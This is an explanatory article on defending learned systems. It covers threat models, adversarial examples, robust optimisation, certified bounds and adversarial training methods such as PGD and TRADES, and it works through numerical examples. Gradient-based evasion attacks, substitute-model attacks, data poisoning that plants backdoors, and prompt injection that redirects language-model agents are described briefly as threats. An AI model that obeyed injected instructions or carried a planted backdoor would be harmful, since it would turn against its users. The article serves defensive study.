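# Adversarial training, robust optimisation and secure multi-party computation as defences for autonomous AI systems

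## Attacks on learned systems and the kinds of promise a defence can make

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against those attacks. It matters for autonomous systems such as driverless cars, robots and software agents built on language models, because they act on inputs that an opponent may have manipulated. Engineers use three techniques to protect these systems. Robust optimisation chooses the option with the best worst-case result over a stated set of cases. Adversarial training applies an approximate version of this idea to neural networks by attacking the network while it learns. Secure multi-party computation ("secure computation" for short), a technique from cryptography, lets several parties compute a result together without revealing their inputs. People class all three as "security", but they offer very different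 kinds of protection. For example, a system with every protection that secure computation offers can still mistake an altered stop sign for a speed limit sign.

### Models, policies and autonomy

In this field, a model is a function with adjustable numbers called weights. It takes an input, such as the brightness of every pixel in a camera image, and returns an output, such as the label "stop sign". A large neural network has billions of weights, and training means finding good values for them. The trainer picks a loss function, which gives each output a score that is close to zero for a confident right answer and large for a confident wrong one. The trainer then computes the gradient, a list with one slope per weight, each giving how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. These steps are repeated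 with the next batch of examples.

An attacker can use the same method but keep the weights fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For an image, this gradient gives the direction in which to change each pixel to raise the loss. Ordinary training software can compute it with little computation, so anyone equipped to train a network already has most of what they need to attack one.

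A policy is a model whose outputs are actions. At each time t, it maps an observation o(t) to an action a(t) = π(o(t)). The action changes the surroundings and so affects the next observation. One error may therefore lead to a situation unlike anything in the policy's training, where it makes more errors.

A system counts as autonomous here if it acts without a person approving each step. If a photo-sorting program mislabels a road sign, somebody can fix the label later, but a car that makes the same mistake will already have crossed the junction. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, cites altered images that made autonomous vehicles swerve into oncoming lanes. It also describes language models that browse the web or type commands into a terminal, where a wrong output can delete a file or send a message.

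### Where an attack can enter

The most studied attacks alter a model's input at run time. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a trained model gives a wrong or harmful output. Examples include a road sign with black and white stickers on it, or a web page containing a sentence meant to redirect the agent that reads it (prompt injection).

An opponent who can alter the training data can also mount a poisoning attack. The corrupted examples may degrade the model's performance generally, or they may plant a backdoor, which leaves the model behaving normally until a chosen trigger appears in the input. The opponent usually needs access during training to plant the backdoor and again after deployment to present the trigger.

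The attacker may also be one of the parties or machines doing the computation. If several hospitals train a model together, a dishonest one could try to reconstruct the others' records from the messages it receives, or send false numbers to distort the result. A rented server could do either. Encrypting the traffic between hospitals doesn't stop someone from putting stickers on a stop sign to make a vehicle misread it, so any description of a defence has to specify which route of attack it covers.

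### Stating the opponent

A threat model is a statement of what an attacker wants, can change and knows. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) treat it as part of the defence. They argue that without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible to falsify or trivially false, because an attacker who can replace the whole image will always succeed.

Attackers have different goals. Some want a system to make any error, while others need a specific one. A virus writer, for example, only wants malicious files to be classified as harmless. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) also distinguishes attacks that evade a system from those that make it useless to its legitimate users and those that extract private information.

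The perturbation set defines what the attacker can change. For an input x, it usually contains every x′ within some distance ε of x. With images, the common rule is that no pixel value may change by more than ε, often set to 8/255, or eight steps on a brightness scale of 256 levels. The limit is small so that the true label should stay the same, which makes any change of answer an error by the model. The limit is also somewhat artificial, since a disguised virus need not resemble the original file as long as it still runs. Carlini and colleagues concede that such sets match real threats poorly, but defend them because a model that fails against these attacks will almost certainly fail against less restricted ones too. Real attackers may not use mathematical methods. Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing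 detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had made them by cropping, masking and blurring.

Attackers also differ in what they know about the model. A white-box attacker knows the model's weights and can compute gradients directly. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds a "no-box" attacker who lacks that access, and various grey-box attackers fall between these cases. Biggio and Roli doubt that anybody attacks in complete ignorance. Someone attacking an animal classifier, for example, knows that it learned from pictures of animals. They can collect such pictures, train a substitute model, run a white-box attack on the substitute and try the results on the target.

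White-box evaluations assume that the attacker has the model's weights, though real attackers seldom do. This assumption follows Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should remain secure even if the attacker knows everything about how it works except a secret such as a key. Carlini and colleagues ask that any such secret be easy to replace and impossible to extract by querying the system. A fixed random vector added to every output fails the second condition, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. A defence that holds against white-box attackers also holds against black-box attackers, but the converse is not necessarily true.

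An adaptive attack uses knowledge of a particular defence to break it. Its designer studies why existing attacks fail against that defence, then builds a new one with enough computation to succeed. Carlini and colleagues consider tests without adaptive attacks of very limited use, because standard attacks were designed against older defences.

### How small changes add up

A linear classifier is the simplest model that shows the problem. It multiplies each number in the input by a weight, adds the products to get a score, and classifies the input by the score's sign. Suppose a positive score means "obstacle" and a negative one means "clear road". With weights (2, −1, 3) and input (0.2, 0.5, 0.2), the score is 0.4 − 0.5 + 0.6 = 0.5, so the classifier outputs "obstacle".

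An attacker who can move each input by at most 0.1 lowers the score by reducing the inputs with positive weights and raising the one with a negative weight, which gives (0.1, 0.6, 0.1). The new score is 0.2 − 0.6 + 0.3 = −0.1, so the answer is "clear road". The score falls by 0.1 × (2 + 1 + 3) = 0.6, which is the step size times the sum of the weights' absolute values. For a linear model, the gradient of the score with respect to the input is the list of weights, so its signs show which way to move each input.

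Random disturbance is much less dangerous. Shifting each of the three inputs up or down by exactly 0.1 gives eight combinations, and only one of them flips the answer.

The gap widens with the number of inputs. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, put it in a short formula: with n inputs, weights of average size m and a step of ε, the worst-case change is εmn. A colour image 224 pixels on a side has 150,528 input values. If every weight has size 0.01 and each value may move by 8/255, the worst-case change in the score is about 47. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel, because their typical effect grows only with the square root of n, and here it comes to about 0.12. So no single pixel changes enough for anyone to notice, and the score moves enormously. (The argument does assume that the weights stay about the same size as inputs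 are added. If they shrink fast enough, the effect goes away.)

Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a linear model that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. The model misclassified 1.6% of the original images and 99% after the worst-case shift, with ε at a quarter of the brightness range. People can still read digits altered that much. The researchers suggested that deep networks fail for the same reason, since designers build them to behave almost linearly so that they are easy to train.

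### The discovery

Attacks on learned systems predate deep networks. Biggio and Roli trace the field to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes to an email could get it past a linear spam filter and leave the message readable. Even earlier, others had fooled fingerprint readers with plastic-like fakes. Around 2013, two groups independently began using gradients to attack much more flexible models.

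Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017, first presented in 2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, attacked detectors of malicious PDF files. The detectors counted keywords in a file, and the attacker could add keywords but not remove any. Adding five to ten keywords nearly always got a file past a linear detector. An attacker without access to the model, who trained a substitute on 100 files labelled by the target, did only slightly worse.

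In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues did the same to image recognition and coined the term "adversarial examples". They searched for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label of their choosing, and for every image they tried, they found one that was hard to see. On handwritten digits, changes averaging about 6% of the brightness range reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise about sixteen times larger made the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still labelled about half of them correctly.

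The changes also carried over between models. Examples built against one small network caused a 20.3% error rate in another with a different architecture, while somewhat larger random noise caused no errors. A black-box attacker with a substitute model relies on this effect.

### Four kinds of promise

The weakest promise a defence can make is an empirical report that certain attacks, confined to a given perturbation set, failed on a certain share of the test inputs. The usual measure is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. A weak attack can make this figure too high, but never too low. Someone who tested the three-input classifier with only the seven harmless shifts would report perfect resistance, even though the eighth shift defeats it.

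This happened in the PDF experiments, where the neural networks at first looked much sturdier than the other detectors. Biggio and colleagues found that the attack had stalled because the gradient was close to zero over large regions. It made progress again when they added a term that pulled the altered files towards legitimate ones. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) describes a decade in which optimistic claims repeatedly failed under stronger attacks or wider threat models. More random testing does not solve the problem. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails once in a billion. An attack must stay inside the stated perturbation set to refute a defence's claim fairly, though one outside it may still show that the defence has little practical use.

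A proof over the perturbation set is much stronger. For the linear classifier it takes one line. Moving each input by at most ε changes the score by at most 6ε, so with a score of 0.5 the answer cannot flip while ε is below about 0.083, whatever the attack. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs for which such a proof exists and the answer is correct. If a change inside the set did flip the answer, there would have to be a mistake in the proof or in the program that produced it. Such mistakes do occur, and Talluri mentions a benchmark that exposed bugs in three established programs for verifying neural networks. For a new input on the road, where nobody has supplied the right label, the proof establishes only that the answer is stable, and the answer may still be wrong.

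Other guarantees concern averages over data rather than single inputs. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) shows how to compute an upper bound on the average loss under any distribution within a chosen distance of the one that produces the data. The distance is the smallest average movement of data points needed to turn one distribution into the other.

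The attacker's budget here is shared across all inputs. If moves are measured by their squared length and ρ is 0.01, an attacker can move every input by 0.1, or move one input in a hundred by 1.0 and leave the rest unchanged. The bound covers both attacks, but it limits only the average loss and protects no particular input, so a car may still encounter one of the inputs moved by 1.0. A distribution within distance ρ whose average loss exceeds B would refute the bound.

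Cryptographic security concerns how a result is computed. A secure multi-party computation promises that the parties learn only what they would learn if a trusted outsider collected their inputs, computed the agreed function and returned the result. Some protocols guarantee this only against parties who follow the protocol but try to learn extra information, while others also guarantee it against parties who deviate from the protocol. The promise would be false if an attacker within the stated limits could learn more than the result implies or get others to accept a falsified result. Many protocols also assume that some mathematical problem is hard, and their proofs would no longer guarantee security if someone found a fast algorithm for it.

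Vassilev and colleagues contrast proofs of this kind with machine learning, where most defences are used because they appear to work. But the cryptographic guarantee covers only the computation. If the three-input classifier is given the altered input (0.1, 0.6, 0.1) under a perfect protocol, the computation will be private and correct, and the classifier will still return "clear road".

Adversarial training by itself supports the claim that a model resists the attacks tried against it. Robust optimisation minimises the largest loss over a set. When the set consists of perturbations and the problem is simple enough to solve exactly, this gives a proof that covers the whole set. When the set consists of data distributions, it gives a bound on average loss. Secure computation gives the cryptographic promise.

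## Robust optimisation and the worst case in a stated set

Robust optimisation is a way of choosing when some of the quantities in a problem are uncertain. The planner lists the values that an uncertain quantity u might take, which form the uncertainty set U, and picks the decision w with the smallest worst-case loss:

minimise over w: max { loss(w, u) : u in U }

If u is an attacker's change to an input, U is the perturbation set. In a robust Markov decision process, u is how the environment responds to an action.

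Suppose a delivery robot can cross a bridge or take the road. The road always takes 20 minutes. The bridge takes 10 minutes when it is open and 40 when it is closed, which happens on 5% of days. A planner who minimises the average time picks the bridge, which averages 11.5 minutes. A chance constraint requires a limit to hold with a stated probability. A planner who wants the shortest time limit that holds on 95% of days also picks the bridge, because it takes 10 minutes on those days. A planner who uses robust optimisation picks the road, because its worst case is 20 minutes and the bridge's is 40.

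The bridge is probably the better choice if bad weather is what closes it, but if a thief can close it, the 5% is little help in predicting whether it will be open tomorrow. Robust optimisation needs no probabilities, so it suits problems with an opponent. However, its guarantee covers only the cases in U. If the road can flood and the planner left floods out of U, the planner can't rely on the promised 20 minutes.

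*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) traces robust optimisation to the statistician Abraham Wald, who proposed in the 1930s and 1940s to choose the decision whose worst outcome is least bad. In 1973 Allen Soyster applied this rule to linear programs, which minimise a linear cost under linear constraints, by requiring a plan to satisfy its constraints for every possible value of the uncertain coefficients. If each coefficient varies within its own interval, this means solving an ordinary linear program with every coefficient at its worst value, and the resulting plans can be very expensive. In the late 1990s Aharon Ben-Tal and Arkadi Nemirovski instead let the coefficients vary within an ellipsoid, which leaves out the corners where every error is extreme at once, and showed that computers could still solve the problems efficiently.

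### When the worst case has a formula

For a linear classifier, the worst perturbation can be calculated directly, without a search. An attacker who adds δ to the input changes the score by w·δ, the sum of each weight times the change to its input. If each change is at most ε in size, the largest possible change in the score is ε times the sum of the absolute weights (the ℓ1 norm of w), as in the three-input example.

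Other limits on δ lead to other norms of w. If the attacker can move the input by a total straight-line distance of ε, the best δ points along w, and the score changes by ε times the length of w. If the absolute changes may add up to at most ε, the attacker should spend everything on the largest weight. In general, the dual norm ‖w‖\* is the largest value of w·δ over all δ of norm at most 1, and

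max { w·δ : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε } = ε‖w‖\*

For the three-input classifier with weights (2, −1, 3) and ε = 0.1, the three limits allow changes of 0.6, 0.37 and 0.3.

Now let the label y be +1 or −1 and let b be a constant added to the score. The margin y(w·x + b) is positive when the classifier is right, and the worst attack lowers it by exactly ε‖w‖\*. Since the usual training losses never fall as the margin shrinks, the worst loss is just the loss at the reduced margin. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, study the version with logistic loss, no constant b and a limit on each input. The worst-case loss for one example is

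ln(1 + exp(−y w·x + ε‖w‖₁))

The inner maximisation has disappeared, and what remains is an ordinary convex problem in w.

In an example from the same paper, the two data points are (0.5, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.5), both with label +1, and the attacker can move each coordinate by 0.25. Without an attacker, the classifier with the widest margin gives the first coordinate twice the weight of the second. The robust classifier gives the second coordinate no weight, because the attacker can reduce it to zero at the first point. With weight vectors of length 1, switching to the robust classifier raises the smallest margin under attack from 0.22 to 0.25 and lowers the smallest margin on the original points from 0.56 to 0.50.

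Training can be slow even when the formula is simple. Feng and Paudice proved that gradient descent with any constant step size approaches the robust direction, provided some linear classifier can separate the data under every allowed perturbation. But the remaining distance shrinks only like ln ln t / ln t after t steps, and for any number of steps there is a dataset on which the worst-case loss is still a fixed amount above its minimum. In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) proved that when a trainer and an attacker take turns making their best reply to each other, the process may never settle, even for a linear classifier, although a robust equilibrium exists.

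### Regularisation as a robust problem

Many people who have trained a support vector machine have solved a robust optimisation problem without knowing it. A support vector machine is a linear classifier trained with the hinge loss, which is zero for a margin of at least 1 and otherwise equals 1 minus the margin. Training minimises the total hinge loss plus a penalty c‖w‖. Textbooks usually justify this penalty, called regularisation, as a way to stop the classifier from fitting accidents of the training data.

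Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that the penalty is equivalent to an opponent. If no linear classifier separates the training data, the regularised problem has the same solutions as a problem with no penalty in which the opponent may move the training points by a combined distance of c. (Distance here means the dual of the norm in the penalty.)

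The proof relies on the data not being separable, which means that every classifier misclassifies at least one training point. The hinge loss on that point is positive and rises by as much as the margin falls, so an opponent who uses the whole budget on that point adds exactly c‖w‖ to the total loss. Splitting the budget across points can't add more, because a point that receives a share α adds at most αc‖w‖.

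This gives a second explanation of why regularised classifiers work on new data. Xu and colleagues treat the test set as a disturbed copy of the training set. As both sets grow, nearly every test point can be paired with a nearby training point of the same label, and the regularisation penalty bounds the difference in loss between the two. They used this argument to prove, without the usual measures of classifier complexity, that support vector machines approach the best achievable error as data accumulate.

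Regularisation does not by itself make a classifier resistant to adversarial examples, because the budget c covers the whole training set. An attacker who can move each of 10,000 inputs by 0.1 has a combined budget of 1,000, and training with c = 1 gives no guarantee against that attacker. When the attacker has a separate budget for each input, the formula puts ε‖w‖\* inside the loss of each example. There the term has almost no effect on examples with a large margin, whereas the ordinary penalty keeps pushing the weights down.

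### The objective for a neural network

Mądry and colleagues wrote the same problem for a network with weights θ, inputs x, labels y and a perturbation set S:

minimise over θ: E [ max { L(θ, x + δ, y) : δ in S } ]

E is the average over the data. The inner maximisation is the problem of attacking the network, and the outer minimisation is the problem of training it. The worst perturbation for each input is chosen after the weights are fixed, so the formula assumes a white-box attacker. If the whole expression is close to zero, attacks within S almost never succeed.

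Unlike in the linear case, no formula removes the inner problem. Most networks contain ReLUs, units that replace negative numbers with zero, and Sinha and colleagues proved that finding the worst perturbation for such networks is NP-hard. A fast method that always found it would also give fast methods for a huge family of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

The loss also differs slightly from what an attacker wants, which is a wrong label. Networks usually train on cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right label. Cevher's (2023) lecture *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks* compares two outputs for a picture of a dog. In the first, the network gives 49% to "dog" and 51% to "cat", which is an error with a loss of 0.71. In the second, it gives 26% to "dog" and slightly less to each of three other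 labels, which is correct but has a loss of 1.35. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy would therefore prefer the second output. Maximising the score of a wrong label minus that of the right one avoids this problem. Minimising cross-entropy is still sound, because if it stays below 0.69 over the whole of S, the right label always has more than half the probability and no attack in S can work.

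### Danskin's theorem

Training the network requires the gradient of the maximum loss over the allowed perturbations δ. A change in the weights changes the loss at the current worst perturbation, and may also change which perturbation is worst. Danskin's theorem, from the 1960s, allows the trainer to ignore the second effect. No allowed change to δ can raise the loss at the worst perturbation, so if that perturbation is unique, adjusting δ after a small change in the weights raises the loss by a negligible amount compared with the size of the weight change. The trainer can therefore find the worst perturbation, hold it fixed and take an ordinary training step on the altered input.

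The theorem requires a closed and bounded perturbation set and a loss that is differentiable in the weights, with a continuous gradient. The slope of the worst-case loss in any direction is then the largest slope of the loss in that direction among all the worst perturbations. If there is only one worst perturbation, the gradient of the worst-case loss equals the gradient of the loss at that perturbation. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives a version that requires the loss to be convex in the weights instead of differentiable, which rules out neural networks in general.

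When several perturbations tie for the worst, solving the inner problem exactly does not guarantee a descent direction. Mądry and colleagues stated as a corollary that stepping against the gradient at any worst perturbation lowers the worst-case loss, as long as that gradient is not zero. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) showed that this is false. Cevher, one of the researchers, uses the function max { xδ : −1 ≤ δ ≤ 1 }, which equals |x|. At x = 0, every δ is a maximiser. Choosing δ = 1 gives a gradient of 1, but a step in the opposite direction raises |x|.

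In that example x = 0 is already the minimum, so no step could lower the loss. With a second weight, a step against the gradient for one worst-case δ can raise the loss even when another step would lower it. For example, the worst-case loss 2|a| + b is the maximum of 2δa + b over the same δ. At a = 0, choosing δ = 1 gives the gradient (2, 1). A step of size t against it raises 2|a| by 4t and lowers b by t, so the loss goes up by 3t however small the step. Averaging the gradients for δ = 1 and δ = −1 gives (0, 1), and a step against that lowers the loss. For this reason, Latorre and colleagues built a training method that looks for several worst perturbations. Robustness rose faster early in training, but the usual method still did better on a common type of network, and they wrote that current theory cannot explain why.

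An inexact attack is a bigger problem in practice. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives an example with one weight θ, a target output of 0 and an input x′ between −1 and 1. The loss is max(θx′, 0)². At θ = 1 the worst input is x′ = 1, with a loss of 1. But the slope with respect to x′ is zero at x′ = 0, so a gradient attack that starts at x′ = 0 never moves. The gradient with respect to θ is also zero there, so training stops with the worst-case loss still at 1.

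Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that their networks violate the theorem's conditions, because the networks use ReLUs and the attack finds only local maxima. They argue that the kinks in the loss occupy so little of the weight space that training never lands exactly on one. For local maxima, they consider a smaller set S′ in which the perturbation the attack finds is the worst one, so training makes progress against an attacker confined to S′. This is a reasonable explanation of why training works, but a much weaker guarantee, because S′ can change at every step and nobody knows what it leaves out.

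Other researchers also use the theorem where it does not strictly apply. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges this but notes that training on approximate attacks still seems to give good empirical robustness. *Learning Data-Driven Uncertainty Set Partitions for Robust and Adaptive Energy Forecasting* (2025) makes a similar concession for forecasts with missing measurements.

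The approximation also makes a low training loss harder to interpret, because a poor attack can make a network look robust, as it can with robust accuracy.

### Moving the whole distribution

Distributionally robust optimisation gives the opponent a different choice. The uncertainty set contains probability distributions instead of perturbations of one input. Sinha and colleagues use a Wasserstein ball, which contains every distribution that one can reach from the original by moving data points at an average cost of at most ρ:

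minimise over θ: max { average loss under P : W(P, P₀) ≤ ρ }

P₀ is the distribution that produces the data, and W is the lowest such cost. In practice the trainer has only a sample from P₀, so the ball used in training is centred on that sample. The cost function can describe a particular attacker. An infinite cost for changing a label restricts the attacker to altering the input, and an infinite cost for changing pixels outside one small region of an image restricts the attack to a patch.

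Searching over distributions sounds hopeless, but charging the attacker for movement makes the problem manageable. Let γ be the price of one unit of cost, and define the penalised loss

φ(z₀) = max over z of { loss(z) − γ·cost(z, z₀) }

It follows that loss(z) ≤ φ(z₀) + γ·cost(z, z₀) for every move from z₀ to z. Averaging both sides over an attack whose mean cost is at most ρ gives

average loss under attack ≤ average φ + γρ

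This holds for every penalty γ ≥ 0. The duality result also shows that the best γ makes the two sides equal for the most damaging distribution, so switching to penalties doesn't change the worst-case value.

For example, let the loss be the negative of the score with weights (2, −1, 3), and let the cost be squared distance. The attacker's best move makes φ exceed the original loss by ‖w‖²/(4γ), or 3.5/γ. With ρ = 0.01, the total 3.5/γ + 0.01γ is smallest at γ ≈ 18.7, where it equals 0.37. The dual-norm formula gives the same answer for moving every input by a distance of 0.1. With a linear loss, the attacker gains nothing by concentrating the budget on a few inputs.

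For a neural network, the distance penalty has another benefit. If the loss curves smoothly and γ is large enough, subtracting γ times the squared distance leaves a function with a single peak. Gradient ascent finds that peak quickly, and because there is only one, the conclusion of Danskin's theorem holds. Sinha and colleagues had to use smooth units instead of ReLUs to get this smoothness. In their experiment on handwritten digits, the condition held for 98% of the training data. Training took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other forms of adversarial training.

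After training, the same inequality provides a certificate. With high probability over the choice of training data, the average loss under any distribution in the ball around P₀ is at most γρ, plus the average of φ on the training data, plus a correction for the finite sample. The correction grows with the complexity of the model, and Sinha and colleagues warn that it may make the bound too large for security-critical use. Their plots show the certificate close to the measured worst case, but they omit this correction.

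Applying the inequality directly to a labelled test set avoids the correction. The result also bounds the average, over the test inputs, of the worst loss within cost ρ of each one, but it doesn't give a separate guarantee for each input. Suppose the certified average cross-entropy is 0.07. Each error has a cross-entropy of at least 0.69, so an attacker can cause errors on at most about 10% of the test inputs, but the certificate doesn't identify which ones.

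The method is also limited to small attacks. A large γ penalises movement heavily, so the certificate is tight only for small ρ. For larger ρ, the penalised loss can have many peaks again, and the method becomes a heuristic like the others. On the digits, it matched or beat the other methods against changes too small to notice, but did worse against large ones.

### Does the set contain the attack?

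Every guarantee so far covers only the stated set. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Its accuracy held up to that limit and dropped sharply soon after. Changing the measure of distance can be as damaging as raising the limit, and a real attacker has no reason to keep to the measure used in training. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* tested one model trained against attacks of limited straight-line distance and another trained with a distance meant to imitate human perception. An attack that limited only the sum of the pixel changes reduced both to 0% robust accuracy.

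An obvious remedy is to enlarge the set. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* considers several kinds of perturbation together, so the worst case is the worst across all of them. This covers more attacks, but only of the kinds included in the set.

A set of allowed changes can be too large to defend against. If each pixel may move by more than 0.5, the attacker can turn every image into the same grey square, and no classifier can recover the label. Mądry and colleagues used this to question an earlier report of 70% accuracy at a limit of 0.7, which had relied on a single-step attack. A small network may fail even on a set that is possible to defend against. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against a strong attack, the networks gave the same answer for every image, although ordinary training of the same networks worked.

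The common limit of 8/255 may already be slightly too large for small pictures. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, then showed people the altered images that had fooled it. From this small study they estimated that about 10% of the attacked images no longer fit their original label, such as an image labelled "horse" that people don't see as a horse. A classifier that always agreed with people would therefore score about 90% on that test, and pushing a model beyond that would mean training it to disagree with them.

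The conservatism objection is a more general form of this complaint. It holds that preparing for the worst case makes ordinary performance worse, and that the worst case may never happen. The usual replies shrink the uncertainty set, as Ben-Tal and Nemirovski do with ellipsoids. Xu and colleagues do it by limiting the total disturbance across all m training points to c. They point out that the smallest set that contains theirs but gives each point its own budget allows a total of mc. They also propose choosing c so that the real disturbance stays within it with, say, 95% probability, which gives a chance constraint. Another reply is to let the decision adapt. *Learning Data-Driven Uncertainty Set Partitions for Robust and Adaptive Energy Forecasting* divides the uncertainty set into parts learned from data. If the model can identify which part applies, it needs to prepare only for the worst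 case in that part.

The replies that rely on probability work when the disturbance is noise, since independent errors rarely all push the same way. They fail against someone who chooses the errors. Take the linear classifier with 150,528 inputs from the previous section, with every weight at 0.01 and shifts of up to 8/255. An ellipsoid three times the size of the typical random effect would cover nearly all random shifts and allow the score to change by about 0.37. An attacker who lines up the shifts can change it by 47. So the set containing every allowed shift is accurate if an opponent controls the pixels, even though it looks far too pessimistic to an engineer worried about sensor noise. Adaptive decisions don't have this weakness, as long as the attacker can't fool the system about which part of the set it is in.

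*Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* argues against fixing the limit ε, because the model that does better at one limit may do worse at another. It recommends finding the smallest change to each input that alters the answer. This removes one arbitrary number and shows which inputs are fragile. It still requires choosing a distance measure, and by most of the usual measures a sticker on a stop sign is a very large change, even though it costs the attacker almost nothing.

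## Adversarial training and what it achieves

Adversarial training applies the robust objective to neural networks by generating a new attack on every example at every training step. The network's robustness depends on how strong the attack is, and the amount of computation the attack takes also matters a lot.

### The training loop

The trainer first fixes a perturbation set, which for small images usually lets every pixel move by up to ε = 8/255. Training then repeats three steps:

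1. Draw a batch of labelled examples.
2. Attack every example in the batch, using the current weights.
3. Compute the loss on the altered examples with their original labels, and move the weights to lower it.

The usual attack in step 2 is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the update

δ ← proj(δ + α · sign(∇L))

Here δ is the change to the input so far, and ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, computed at x + δ. Because the step uses only the sign of the gradient, every pixel moves up or down by the same amount, α. The projection then limits each pixel's total change to at most ε. The attack usually starts from a random δ inside the set.

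Bartoldson and colleagues use ten attack steps of 2/255, a common choice for CIFAR-10, which is more than enough to move a pixel across its whole allowed range. Each attack step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, and they estimate that a training step with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary one.

Suppose PGD attacks a classifier with two inputs, x₁ and x₂. The classifier's score is 5x₁x₂ + 0.05, and a positive score is correct. The point (0.2, 0.04) scores 0.09. The attack starts from δ = 0, with ε = 0.1 and α = 0.08. Lowering the score raises the loss, so the attack moves each input against the score's gradient, (5x₂, 5x₁).

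- **Step 1.** The gradient is (0.2, 1). Both entries are positive, so both inputs go down by 0.08, to (0.12, −0.04). The score is now 0.026, which is still correct.
- **Step 2.** The gradient is now (−0.2, 0.6). Its first entry has changed sign, so the first input goes back up to 0.2 and the second goes down to −0.12. The second input has now moved by 0.16, which is too far, and the projection returns it to −0.06. The score is −0.01, and the classifier is wrong.

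Two more steps would take the first input to 0.3 and the score to −0.04, the lowest score in the set. A trainer who stopped after two steps would update the weights on (0.2, −0.06) with the original label.

### One-step training and its collapse

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an attack that needs less computation because it takes a single full-size step, δ = ε · sign(∇L). On the two-input classifier, this step lowers both inputs by 0.1 and gives a score of 0.02, so the attack fails even though a successful one exists. A single step is reliable only if the gradient keeps roughly the same direction across the whole set of allowed perturbations.

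Training on one-step attacks can also cause a failure that Wong, Rice and Kolter described in 2020 and researchers now call catastrophic overfitting. Within a few passes through the training data, accuracy against PGD falls to about zero, while accuracy against the one-step attack rises sharply, sometimes above the accuracy on unaltered images. Someone who measured only accuracy against the one-step attack would therefore miss the failure.

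In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) attribute the collapse to the fixed step size. The network only trains on points at one distance from each image, so it can learn to classify those points correctly while the loss curves sharply at shorter distances. They tested a network that had collapsed during training at 8/255 by attacking it with single steps of other sizes. Accuracy stayed high at 6/255 but dropped sharply at the smaller step size of 2/255.

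Wong and colleagues found that starting the single step from a random point can prevent the collapse. On RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers, their network has a robust accuracy of 43.21%, compared with 44.04% for the larger network that Mądry and colleagues trained with multi-step PGD. But random starts don't work on every dataset, and many later remedies need extra gradient computations or tuning for each dataset, which uses up much of the computation that single-step training saves.

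*SORA* computes its warning signal from two input gradients with very little extra work. One-step training already computes the gradient at the starting point, and the weight update provides the one at the attacked point. If the loss is nearly linear, the two gradients point in nearly the same direction, so the cosine of the angle between them is close to 1. In the two-input example, the gradient turned from (0.2, 1) to (−0.2, 0.6), a cosine of 0.87. In one CIFAR-10 run, the cosine began to fall about 50 batches before accuracy against PGD visibly diverged from accuracy against the one-step attack.

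The method uses a similar comparison of gradients to set the step size for the next batch. The step shrinks when the loss is curved and can grow to 2ε when it isn't, and each pixel's step is a random fraction of that size. On PathMNIST, a set of medical images, Teymourian and colleagues measured 35.54% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, the standard ensemble of four attacks. Plain one-step training got 0.42%, and two newer one-step methods got under 2%. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, the lead over the better of those two was only 1.4 points, so the method helps most where other one-step methods fail. On CIFAR-10, the step size stayed at its maximum for nearly the whole run, so the method rarely adjusted it.

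### TRADES

Plain adversarial training looks only at the attacked image. Zhang and colleagues proposed a different loss in 2019, called TRADES, which has one term for accuracy and another for stability:

loss = L(f(x), y) + β · max { KL(f(x) ‖ f(x + δ)) : δ in S }

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the network's output probabilities on the attacked image differ from those on the original. The second term does not depend on the label, so it is zero when the attack leaves the output probabilities unchanged, even if the network's answer is wrong. The weight β sets how heavily changes in the output are penalised.

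Suppose there are two labels. Network A gives the correct label a probability of 90% on the original image and 60% under attack. Network B gives it 70% and 65%. A's loss is 0.105 + 0.226β and B's is 0.357 + 0.006β. With β = 1, A has the lower loss, at 0.33 against 0.36. With β = 5, the value Bartoldson and colleagues use, B has the lower loss, at 0.38 against 1.24. Raising β therefore favours networks that are less confident on ordinary images but whose predictions change less under attack.

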